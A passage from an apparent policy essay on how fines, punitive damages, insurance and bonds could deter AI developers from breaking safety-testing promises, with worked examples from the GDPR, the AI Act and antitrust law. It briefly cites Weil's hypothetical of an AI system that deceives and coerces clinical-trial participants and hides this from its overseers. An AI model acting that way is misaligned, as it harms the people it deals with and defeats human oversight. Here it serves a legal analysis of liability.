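Both developers' fines therefore start at 1.2% of turnover, but releasing early gains the large developer 0.9% of its turnover and the small one 10%. The small developer's expected fine is €195,000, compared with a gain of €5 million. It also expects to pay the bank €10 million in compensation, which is a much stronger incentive to wait, provided the contract does not cap its liability.

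### Whose turnover counts

Many AI developers belong to larger groups or have large companies as investors, so the maximum fine depends heavily on which companies' sales a regulator may count. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this in a case about Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that Berlin's regulator had fined for keeping tenants' data. The court borrowed the concept of an "undertaking" from competition law, where it means an economic unit that may include several companies. The maximum fine is a percentage of the whole undertaking's worldwide turnover in the preceding business year, according to IEU Monitoring's summary of the ruling.

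The Court of Justice ruled on the subject again in February 2025, in a case about ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer owned by the Lars Larsen Group. ILVA had broken the GDPR in its handling of data on 350,000 customers. The prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner, based on the group's turnover, but the first court imposed 100,000 kroner, based on ILVA's own turnover (Slaughter and May, *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*). The Court of Justice confirmed that the group's turnover sets the maximum fine. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, reads the judgment as allowing a fine calculated on the entire group's turnover.

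The actual fine has to reflect the real economic capacity of the company that receives it, and the undertaking is also relevant to judging that capacity, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"*. So a small subsidiary of a rich group can face a large fine, but the regulator still has to explain the amount.

Ownership usually determines which companies belong to the undertaking. If a parent company holds all or nearly all of a subsidiary's shares, the regulator may presume that the parent controls it unless the parent proves otherwise. If the parent holds less, the regulator must show that the parent has actually used decisive influence over the subsidiary. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet's sales would count under this approach. Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI would not be enough by itself to include Microsoft's sales.

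The same approach less clearly applies to model providers under the AI Act. Article 101 refers to 3% of "their" turnover, meaning the providers', and does not use the word "undertaking", so a provider could argue that only its own sales count. If that argument succeeded, the large developer could move its models into a new subsidiary with no sales and cut its maximum fine from €600 million to €15 million. A court would have good reason to reject a reading that makes the fine so easy to avoid, and it could follow the GDPR cases instead.

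### The fines so far

European regulators imposed about €1.15 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, according to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report*. Most fines are small. Luxembourg's regulator, for example, issued six that year, between €1,277 and €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). A few very large fines make up most of the money. Five of the large fines best known to the technology industry appear below. Their shares of turnover are approximate because they use converted dollar revenues and, for TikTok and OpenAI, press estimates of revenue.

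| Company and year | Fine | Share of worldwide turnover | Reason | Company's response or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | Targeted advertising | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | Sending Facebook users' data to the United States | Said it would appeal |
| OpenAI, 2024 | €15 million | 1% to 2% | Using personal data to train ChatGPT, among other breaches | Said it would appeal |
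| TikTok, 2025 | €530 million | 0.4% | Sending users' data to China | Said it would appeal |
| Google, 2026 | €403 million | 0.1% | Location data | Six months to comply |

None of these fines came near 4% of turnover. Meta's, the largest, was a little over a quarter of the legal maximum. If fined the same share of turnover as Meta, the large developer would pay about €220 million for its early release, and its expected cost would be €55 million.

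OpenAI complained that Italy's fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question. That can be true even if the fine was only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's worldwide sales. The fine would have been much smaller if Italy's regulator had based it on the gain from Italian users alone.

A regulator may also have to wait to collect a fine it has imposed. In Ireland, where the regulator supervises many of the big American technology companies, a fine is payable only after a court has confirmed it or dealt with the company's appeal. Even a failed appeal can therefore delay payment for years.

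Amazon's case shows that a court can annul a fine even when the breach is proved. Luxembourg's data protection commission, the CNPD, fined Amazon in July 2021, and Amazon lost its first appeal in March 2025. A year later, the Administrative Court annulled the fine, although according to CNPD (2026) it agreed with nearly all of the commission's findings on the law, including that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its advertising system.

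PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) gives the court's two main reasons. One came from the Deutsche Wohnen ruling, which had also held that a regulator can fine a company only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A company is negligent if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was unlawful. The commission had never examined whether Amazon's breach was intentional or negligent. It had accepted that Amazon acted in good faith and treated this as a reason for a lower fine. The ruling came more than two years after the commission's decision, but the court applied it because a Court of Justice judgment explains what the law has always meant.

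The other reason was that the commission had imposed a fine without first considering whether an order or a reprimand would have been enough. It now has to examine both points again, and five years after the fine, Amazon owes nothing. In August 2026 the commission's president, Tine Larsen, said that the commission was working on a new decision with the other EU regulators, and that it was too early to say when it would come or what it would be, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). In France, the highest administrative court reduced a separate Amazon fine from €32 million to €15 million in December 2025.

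Article 101 of the AI Act also requires fault, but this requirement is unlikely to protect a developer that releases a model early, because the breach is deliberate.

European regulators have since tried to make fines more predictable. The EDPB's *The Irish Data Protection Commission fines Google 403 000 000 EUR* (2026) describes the Google decision and draft guidelines, both from September 2026. Under the draft, a regulator must first establish fault and should then normally impose a fine unless the breach is minor. This strong presumption in favour of fining raises the detection probability, which includes the chance of an actual penalty. It also comes close to what the Luxembourg court objected to, so in the last step of the method the regulator will have to actually consider whether a fine is appropriate in the particular case.

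### Delay, and whether fines change conduct

Ireland's regulator opened its inquiry into Google in February 2020 and reached a decision in September 2026, about six and a half years later. If the large developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a €600 million fine paid after that delay costs it about €320 million in today's terms. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost falls from €150 million to about €80 million.

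A turnover-based maximum partly offsets what a developer gains by delaying a case. Under the GDPR, the regulator bases the maximum on turnover in the year before its decision, not the year of the breach. If a developer's sales grow by 10% a year while the case continues, its maximum fine grows at the same rate, so a developer facing the maximum gains nothing from the delay. AI developers have often grown much faster than that, so delay could even leave them worse off. A fixed maximum, like California's $1 million, loses value over time.

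It is hard to tell whether the fines have made companies behave better. The GDPR began to apply to every company on the same day, so there is no obvious group of similar companies outside it to compare against, and regulators tend to choose the worst offenders for large fines.

Amazon stopped relying on its own "legitimate interests" to justify targeted advertising and began asking users for consent, and by January 2026 the regulator, the CNPD, accepted that it was complying. The CNPD credits its own action for the change. But its 2021 decision included both a fine and an order to comply, and the order was backed by a daily penalty of €746,000, according to PPC Land. A judge suspended the order's enforcement in December 2021, and Amazon never paid the fine. The prospect of having to pay, the order, and the wish to avoid further litigation may each have contributed to the change.

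Warnings alone may do little. The French regulator twice reminded the engineering company EXTIA of its duties before fining it €300,000 in July 2026 for ignoring requests to delete personal data. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case and companies that obeyed a reminder were not fined.

### Penalties tied to the cost of computing

SB 1047, the predecessor of California's SB 53, would have based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model rather than on turnover. The maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These percentages would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed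 it in 2024, and the legislature dropped this approach in favour of $1 million per violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes.

Suppose the large developer spent €1 billion on computing to train the model in the example. Its maximum penalty would be €100 million for a first violation and €300 million for a later one. With a 25% detection probability, the expected penalties are €25 million and €75 million, both far below the €180 million gain. A first-violation penalty would reach the €720 million needed to match that gain only for a model that cost €7.2 billion to train. The small developer's model, which cost €30 million, would fall outside the bill.

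Basing fines on the cost of computing has a clear advantage over basing them on turnover. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would then be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be zero. If its training run cost €1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of €100 million. A fine based on computing cost also relates to the model that the promise was about, so the company's unrelated sales don't affect it.

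Training cost is a poor guide to how many people use a model or what the developer gains by releasing it early. It also falls over time as chips and methods improve. A model that cost €1 billion to train one year might cost €300 million to reproduce two years later. If fines were proportional to training cost, the penalty for breaking the same promise about an equally dangerous model would then fall by 70%. Developers would also have another reason to argue about what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs or later refinement of the model.

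### Whether the size of the firm should matter

Turnover does not appear in the condition for a profitable breach, *G* > *pF*. If two companies can each gain €10 million from the same breach, and each has a 25% chance of having to pay a penalty, then one just above €40 million deters both, even if one company has a turnover of €100 million and the other €100 billion.

Economists' central argument against scaling penalties to size is that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterring harmful conduct. Polinsky and Shavell make this argument, as do Abraham and Jeffries (1989) in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*. Abraham and Jeffries would keep evidence of wealth out of private lawsuits for punitive damages. They also object that such evidence encourages juries to punish defendants for who they are, and to assume that a rich company caught once must have done the same thing many times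 without being caught.

That last worry applies less to the multiplier principle. It also makes a company pay for breaches that nobody caught, but a court using *H*/*p* has to state its estimate of the detection probability, and the developer can challenge that estimate. A percentage of turnover could include the same guess without anyone having to defend it.

Scaling fines to turnover can also produce very different maximum fines for the same breach. Suppose a supermarket group with a turnover of €100 billion and a software company with a turnover of €500 million each promise to test the same customer service chatbot, and both skip the tests. At 3% of turnover, the supermarket's maximum is €3 billion and the software company's is €15 million, though the gain and the harm may be the same. The supermarket therefore has a reason to pay an outside company to run its chatbot, even if that company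 is less careful. If the fine is based on the whole group's turnover, the supermarket can't lower its maximum by using a subsidiary, but it still can by using an independent supplier.

Supporters of turnover-based fines can reply that regulators rarely know the gain from a breach, and that a company's size is a reasonable stand-in for it. A head start over a rival is worth more to a company with 100 million customers than to one with 100,000. If the gain is a share *g* of turnover and the penalty is a share *s*, the penalty deters the breach when *s* > *g*/*p*, and one percentage could work for companies of every size.

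But *g* would have to be similar across companies, and it probably isn't. In the example it is 0.9% for the large developer and 10% for the small one, so the necessary penalties are 3.6% and 40% of turnover. Small companies often depend on a single product, so one early launch can greatly change their annual results. With a 25% detection probability, a fine capped at 3% of turnover deters only breaches worth up to 0.75% of turnover, less than three days' sales.

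A company's size may also reflect how many people its breach could hurt, but a regulator can often count them directly. The French regulator knew that an attacker had reached the data of 524,867 patients of a private hospital and 202,246 people whom patients had named as trusted contacts. It fined the hospital €500,000, or about €0.70 per person. In the ILVA case, the Danish prosecutor sought about 4 kroner per customer, and the first court imposed less than a third of a krone per customer.

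The people at risk are harder to count when they are strangers, because nobody can list in advance everyone a criminal might defraud with an untested model. Turnover might then be a rough guide to exposure, but it is a poor one for AI, since a small developer can publish a powerful model that anyone can download. In the example, the small developer causes €40 million of harm, the same as the large one, and that is 80% of the small developer's yearly sales.

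Scaling fines to turnover also makes senior executives more likely to notice them. California's maximum of $1 million is less than half an hour of the large developer's sales. A company that calculated perfectly would weigh that fine correctly against a small gain, but real companies delegate decisions, and the executives who decide when to launch may never hear about an amount that small. They would hear about a fine of 1% of turnover. This argument supports a minimum fine large enough to get the board's attention more than it supports fines that rise in strict proportion to turnover.

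People who care about punishment as well as deterrence have a stronger reason to consider a company's size. Several European and Latin American countries set criminal fines in "day-fines". A court chooses a number of days based on how serious the crime was and multiplies it by a share of the offender's daily income. The aim is for the same crime to hurt rich and poor offenders equally. In *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages*, Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko propose adapting this to American civil cases. A court would multiply the severity of the wrong by the defendant's daily income, subtract the compensation, and add anything left over to the compensation as punitive damages.

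If a court set the total for the early release at ten days' income, using turnover as a stand-in for income, the large developer would owe about €548 million, of which €40 million would be compensation and €508 million punitive damages. That is still below the €720 million needed to deter it. Ten days' turnover for the small developer is €1.4 million, less than the €40 million it would owe in compensation, so it would pay no punitive damages. An equal burden is also harder to apply to companies, because shareholders bear the fine and a pension fund may own part of a rich developer.

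Turnover is therefore better suited to setting the maximum fine than the fine itself. The maximum only has to be high enough for the worst breaches, and regulators can calculate it from a company's accounts without knowing the harm or the gain. Below that maximum, the fine should depend on the harm, the gain and the probability of detection. The GDPR method partly does the opposite, because it uses turnover to set the starting amount and adjusts for the gain near the end.

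### The maximum fines for the two developers

With a 25% detection probability, these are the expected fines at the legal maximum, to set against gains of €180 million and €5 million:

| Rule | Large developer's maximum | Large developer's expected fine | Small developer's maximum | Small developer's expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | €600 million | €150 million | €15 million | €3.75 million |
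| A GDPR-type maximum of 4% or €20 million | €800 million | €200 million | €20 million | €5 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | €100 million | €25 million | None | None |

The AI Act's fine alone would not stop either developer from releasing early, even if the Commission always imposed the maximum. A GDPR-type maximum would stop the large developer and leave the small one at break-even. The extra percentage point is enough to stop the large developer only because *p* is 25%. If *p* were 20%, the expected fine would be €160 million and the large developer would release early.

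The small developer's €15 million maximum depends on whether the AI Act's lower limits for small companies apply to it. Those limits cover only fines under Article 99. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no such rule, so the maximum is the higher of the two amounts. The Commission must still set a proportionate fine and take into account any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

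If the small developer had built a chatbot on another company's model and broken one of the duties in Article 99, its maximum fine would be 3% of its €50 million turnover, or €1.5 million, and its expected fine would be €375,000. Because it provides its own general-purpose model, both figures are ten times as high. The lower maximum protects a start-up from ruin over a paperwork mistake, but it also applies to a deliberate breach that earns the company €5 million.

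## The case for charging for the risk taken

If a developer releases a model before its outside testers finish and nothing goes wrong, the measurable harm is zero. Compensation is then zero, and so is a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. But the release still exposed strangers to a risk that the developer had promised to control, and that risk may have included a small chance of a loss too large for any company to pay for. Under the fifth position, the developer pays for that risk.

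Suppose the early release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a €1 trillion loss, perhaps because a criminal could use the untested model to shut down power grids. The expected harm to other people from that risk is €100 million. Adding the €40 million of measurable harm gives a total expected harm of €140 million, and dividing by the 25% detection probability gives a penalty of €560 million. This calculation just extends the multiplier principle to harm that might have happened. It is an illustration and differs from the formula that the American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed for AI.

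The large developer's expected penalty is then €140 million, less than its €180 million gain, so it releases early. It would wait if the chance of the €1 trillion loss were above 1.4 in 10,000. Its decision therefore depends on a difference in probability that nobody can measure reliably.

### Losses larger than the company

Waiting for a catastrophe and making the developer pay then would deter it too little, because a court could order it to pay €1 trillion but could collect only what the company had. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay in full judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a defendant ignores any liability beyond its assets, so someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because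 it can lose only the $100 million. Such a company will take on too many dangerous projects and spend too little on making them safe.

Large firms can have this problem too. Shavell notes that contaminated food or a drug with harmful side effects could cost more than even a large enterprise owns. Suppose again that investors value the large developer at €200 billion, the most its owners can lose. Even if a court were certain to hold it liable, a 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss would cost it €20 million on average, a fifth of the €100 million risk it imposes. The small developer, which can raise at most €30 million, would expect to lose €3,000. A bankrupt company also has no financial reason to prevent further harm, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out.

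Shavell found that the problem is smaller when a company pays only if it was careless, because taking proper care then removes all of its liability. A clear promise could work the same way. Suppose a fully tested model has a 2-in-10,000 chance of causing the €1 trillion loss and an untested one has a 3-in-10,000 chance. If the large developer is liable in both cases, waiting for the testers cuts its expected liability by €20 million. If it is liable only when it broke its promise, waiting cuts its expected liability by €60 million, provided the court doesn't ask whether the tests would have prevented the loss. That is still a third of what it gains by not waiting.

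### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. If a court couldn't collect damages for the catastrophe itself, it would add the catastrophe's expected cost to the damages for the smaller accident, which it can collect. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, so the victims need not be the developer's customers.

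Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. Weil's original paper suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

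Accidents differ in how much they reveal about catastrophic risk, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the total among plaintiffs:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *S* is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- *N* is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that nobody could practically compensate.
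- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that the defendant could pay for.
- *E*ₚ is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, it is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
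- *E*ₐ is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

In the early-release example, *N* is €100 million. Suppose the €40 million of measurable harm falls on two victims. The bank loses €30 million because the model gives its staff wrong answers, and a stranger loses €10 million when the model breaks into its servers. Better answers would do little to prevent a catastrophe and stopping break-ins would do a lot, so the bank's elasticity is 0.2 and the stranger's is 1. The average elasticity, weighted by loss, is 0.4. The bank receives €100 million × 0.75 × 0.5, or €37.5 million, and the stranger receives €100 million × 0.25 × 2.5, or €62.5 million. The stranger suffered a quarter of the harm but gets most of the punitive damages, which gives the developer more reason to prevent break-ins than wrong answers.

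The two awards add up to *N* because the average is weighted by loss. With an unweighted average of 0.6, they would come to only €67 million.

How a court measures *C*ₜ also affects the penalty. Weil defines it as the expected payable harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. Suppose there was only a 50% chance that the early release would cause the €40 million of harm. If the court uses the actual €40 million, the developer owes €100 million in punitive damages half the time, so it pays €50 million on average for a €100 million risk. If the court uses the expected €20 million, the punitive damages double to €200 million and the average payment is €100 million, which matches the risk.

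### What American courts allow

Weil expects the American requirement of malicious or reckless conduct to rule out punitive damages in most cases of AI harm. A broken promise could help a plaintiff meet that requirement. A developer that told the public it would wait for outside testers, and then deliberately didn't, is easier to call reckless than one whose system simply failed.

The constitutional limits are harder to avoid. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a customer had bought a car without being told it had been repainted. The US Supreme Court found that $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times his $4,000 of harm, violated due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

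The award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. In the early-release example, punitive damages of €100 million are only 2.5 times the €40 million of harm and would probably be allowed. But if the early release had caused only €1 million of harm, a limit of nine times the harm would cut the punitive damages from €100 million to €9 million. The limit reduces awards most when the accident was small and the danger large, which is the kind of case Weil designed the proposal for.

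He has some support in the case law. In *Gore*, the Supreme Court said that judges may compare an award with the harm likely to result as well as the harm that occurred. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. People who would have been hurt in a catastrophe that never happened have even less connection to the lawsuit.

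Weil's main reply is that a legislature could change the rules. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argues that a statute would warn companies in advance, which might address much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. He doesn't expect courts to make the change themselves, and he admits that legislatures almost never pass laws that make it easier to sue.

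### Estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the proposal would work even if it were lawful. Accidents correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and courts would probably estimate the correlation inconsistently and without much of the relevant information. Developers would then receive such a noisy signal that a strong legal team might look like a better investment than safety research.

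Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, even an unstated one. A regulator has to guess before anything has happened, while a jury knows how a particular system failed. He suggests that testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If both chances are 1%, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Adding up these scenarios gives a minimum for *N*, since testers will miss some. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer would have known at the time of release.

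This would make the estimate more disciplined but probably not very precise. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, *N* is either €1 billion or €10 million. The value of the lives lost is also uncertain. In almost every American state, damages for a death leave out what the person's life was worth to that person. Weil notes that this rule, read literally, would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, though he doesn't think a court would go that far.

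He also argues that juries don't need to be accurate, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. That would be true if developers paid every award in full. But a company can't pay more than it has, and judges would reduce awards that exceed the constitutional ratio. These limits would reduce only the overestimates, so the average payment would be too low.

### Fewer warnings, the same danger

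Under Weil's proposal, a developer pays for catastrophic risk only if a smaller accident comes first. The developer could therefore save money by preventing or hiding small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

Suppose the developer trains its model to avoid small accidents, so that the chance of the €40 million harm falls from 50% to 5%, while the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 in 10,000. If courts use the actual harm for *C*ₜ, the average punitive payment falls from €50 million to €5 million. If they use the expected harm, which is now €2 million, the award rises to €2 billion and the average payment is still €100 million. But €2 billion is 50 times the actual harm. If awards were limited to nine times the actual harm, the award would fall to €360 million and the average payment to €18 million.

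Weil accepts that this is a weakness. His formula limits it by giving most weight to accidents closely connected to the catastrophic risk, since a developer that works to prevent those accidents also reduces that risk. He also says that such accidents needn't be common, as long as developers expect them. He thinks other policies are necessary if companies are confident that no warning accident will happen.

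The formula doesn't help with the separate problem of developers hiding accidents. Punitive damages increase what a developer saves by concealing a €40 million accident from €40 million to at least €140 million. Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 attack for itself, but a developer whose agents damage only its own systems could more easily keep quiet.

### When the developer thinks the risk is tiny

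A developer may break its promise because it believes that its model is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this case with an economic model. A developer can release an algorithm to everybody, or first test it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. The paper assumes that developers are more optimistic than regulators and that nobody can observe what a developer believes.

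They first consider a tax equal to the damage that actually occurs. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, the tax leads the developer to make the right choices. An optimistic developer expects a smaller bill and releases too much. If the large developer believes the chance of a €1 trillion loss is 1 in a million, it expects a bill of €1 million instead of €100 million.

If the regulator instead taxed the harm it expects, an optimistic developer would test on too many people, because it also overestimates how much it will earn after a successful test. The regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

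The model's best policy is to limit the number of test users and then allow or forbid a full release depending on the results. This policy works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe, and even if developers can't pay for large damages. However, the model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so a wrongly pessimistic regulator would block useful algorithms.

This objection is strong against relying on liability after a catastrophe, but weaker against a penalty for breaking a promise, because the penalty's size doesn't depend on what the developer believes. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible still owes €560 million if a regulator catches it releasing early. Weil's proposal falls in between, because the court estimates the risk, but an optimistic developer won't expect the accident that brings it to court.

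The limits on testing and release also need a penalty to enforce them. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the efficient choice would have the same effect as their policy. Such a tax is close to a gain-based sanction.

### Getting money from companies that can't pay

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer, which is likely to be more cautious. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows how compulsory insurance helps when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of only $1,000, while the expected harm is $10,000. If the law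 makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm.

Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise, it can make them less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. A promise of outside testing suits insurance because the insurer can ask for the testers' report before the model goes on sale. But courts sometimes refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that violates public policy, and an insurer might use this to avoid paying for a deliberate early release.

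The larger difficulty is how much insurers will cover. Weil told AXRP that policies currently reach about $10 billion. If that is treated as €10 billion, the premium for a 1-in-10,000 chance would be €1 million, only 1% of the risk. Compulsory cover would also depend on an industry in which many insurers are leaving the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report by The Information that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

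A bond is money that a developer deposits before release and loses if it breaks its promise. The regulator already holds the money, so it doesn't matter if the developer later goes bankrupt, and the developer gains much less from years of appeals. But some companies can't raise the deposit. Shavell finds the same problem with minimum asset requirements. They exclude some firms that ought to be allowed to operate, so the best minimum is lower than the harm a firm could cause.

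A regulator can require a smaller bond if it returns the bond only when the developer produces the testers' signed report, dated before the release. The developer then has to prove that it kept its promise, so the chance of losing the bond after a breach is close to 100%. A bond slightly above €5 million would be enough for the small developer, compared with a penalty of more than €20 million at a 25% detection probability. The large developer would need a bond of more than €180 million. A court might refuse to enforce a private bond because it considers the bond a penalty, so it would be safer to create these bonds by statute.

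*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't. Each would pay according to how risky it is, judged by measures such as computing power and AI revenue. American states use a similar system to protect the customers of failed insurers. To discourage recklessness, the other companies might pay only after the responsible company had run out of money.

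Suppose the industry has five developers, each worth €200 billion. If one causes a €1 trillion loss, all five would have to give up everything they own, so the scheme is more realistic for a loss of about €300 billion. The scheme also doesn't directly change the responsible company's incentives, since that company can still lose only €200 billion. The effect has to come from its rivals, which would have a reason to check that it finished its tests. Friedman thinks this could lead to shared safety standards and outside audits. But rivals also profit from delaying each other's launches, so a developer could reasonably distrust their objections.

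The table compares what each developer would pay on average for the €100 million catastrophic risk. The first three rows assume that a court would certainly hold the developer liable after a catastrophe. The last row shows the part of the €560 million penalty that reflects this risk. A regulator could collect that part after any detected breach.

| Arrangement | Large developer | Small developer |
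|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | €20 million | €3,000 |
| Ordinary liability plus €10 billion of compulsory insurance | €21 million | About €1 million |
| Shared residual liability | €20 million, with rivals bearing €80 million | €3,000, with the large companies bearing nearly €100 million |
| €400 million penalty for the risk, at a 25% detection probability | €100 million | At most €7.5 million, because it can pay only €30 million |

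Governments have limited nuclear operators' liability for similar losses and provided some of the cover themselves. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the most insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other countries. That totals €1.5 billion, or 0.15% of a €1 trillion loss. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it leaves the public with the largest risks. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

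Trout proposes that the government cover losses from AI catastrophes but charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. American nuclear operators paid fees that depended only on a plant's maximum power, so being more careful did not lower their fees. To get better estimates, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. This method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, is designed to give honest answers the highest reward.

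A developer would pay Trout's fee before it broke any promise about release, so the fee alone wouldn't discourage an early launch. The government could fix this by refunding part of the fee when the testers finish.

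## What antitrust shows about fixed multipliers and unknown detection rates

Price-fixing law has the longest record of penalties above the measurable harm. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to raise prices, divide up customers or rig bids. Its members, like a developer that skips a promised test, expect to keep their gains unless somebody finds out. The United States lets victims claim three times their loss and also fines the companies. The European Union relies mainly on fines. Neither system has courts estimate the chance of detection case by case.

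### Three times the damages

Section 4 of the Clayton Act (U.S. Code, *Suits by persons injured*, 2024) entitles anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation to "threefold the damages by him sustained", plus legal costs and a reasonable lawyer's fee. Congress had already used this multiplier in the Sherman Act of 1890, and the English Parliament used it against monopolists in 1624. Congress did not calculate it from a detection rate. Under the multiplier principle, three is the right number only if a violator pays one time in three.

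Landes's 1983 article worked out which harms an antitrust penalty should be based on. Suppose some companies sell a million units a year at €100 each, which just covers their costs. They form a cartel and charge €120, and sales fall to 800,000. The remaining buyers overpay by €16 million in total. Other buyers valued the missing 200,000 units at more than €100 but go without, which costs them about €2 million. Landes would add the two losses and divide the total by the probability of detection to set the penalty. The expected penalty is then about €18 million, which exceeds the cartel's €16 million gain, so the cartel isn't worth forming.

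Landes based the penalty on the harm to others instead of the gain because some agreements also cut costs. If cooperating saved these companies €3 million, they would gain €19 million and go ahead. Society would be better off, saving €3 million and losing only the €2 million of missing sales. A penalty based on the gain would have blocked the agreement. A penalty based only on the overcharge would allow an agreement that saved €1 million but lost society €2 million.

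In 1993 the law professor Robert Lande argued that treble damages are closer to single damages, because the amount being trebled is too small and is paid too late. The treble-damages statute lets a court award interest only from the day the plaintiff serves the claim, and only on the actual damages before trebling. Courts also leave out some of the harm, including the loss to people who stopped buying. Companies outside the cartel often raise their prices when the cartel does, and their customers usually cannot recover damages either.

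For example, suppose a cartel overcharges its customers by €10 million a year for five years. The customers sue three years after the cartel ends and win five years after that. At 8% interest, the money they lost is worth about €113 million by then. If the harm that courts leave out adds another fifth, the true loss is about €135 million. Three times the €50 million overcharge is €150 million, only 1.1 times the loss, and a settlement below €135 million would not fully compensate the victims. The result depends heavily on the delay. If the judgment came two years after the cartel ended, the award would be nearly 1.8 times the loss.

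### How American judges and the European Commission calculate a cartel fine

To set a fine for price-fixing, an American judge starts with 20% of the sales that the cartel affected. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing guidelines for federal courts, estimated the average gain from price-fixing at 10% of the selling price, according to its *Primer on Antitrust Offenses* (2023). It doubled that figure because buyers lose more than the cartel gains, and based the fine on sales because working out the real gain or loss in each case takes too much time and money.

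The judge then multiplies the result by a number that depends on the company's culpability score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets this multiplier between 1 and 2 for a score of 5, and between 2 and 4 for a score of 10 or more. A company scores more points if it is large and its senior managers took part, and fewer if it cooperates. The multiplier can be as low as 0.05 for other crimes, but it is never below 0.75 in cartel cases, so the fine starts at 15% of affected sales even in the least serious case.

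The law caps fines at $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the violation if that is higher. A fine above $100 million therefore requires the proof of gain or loss that the 20% rule was meant to avoid. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a $500 million fine on AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of display screens, after counting the gains of the whole cartel.

In the EU, the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) describes the method that the Commission adopted in 2006:

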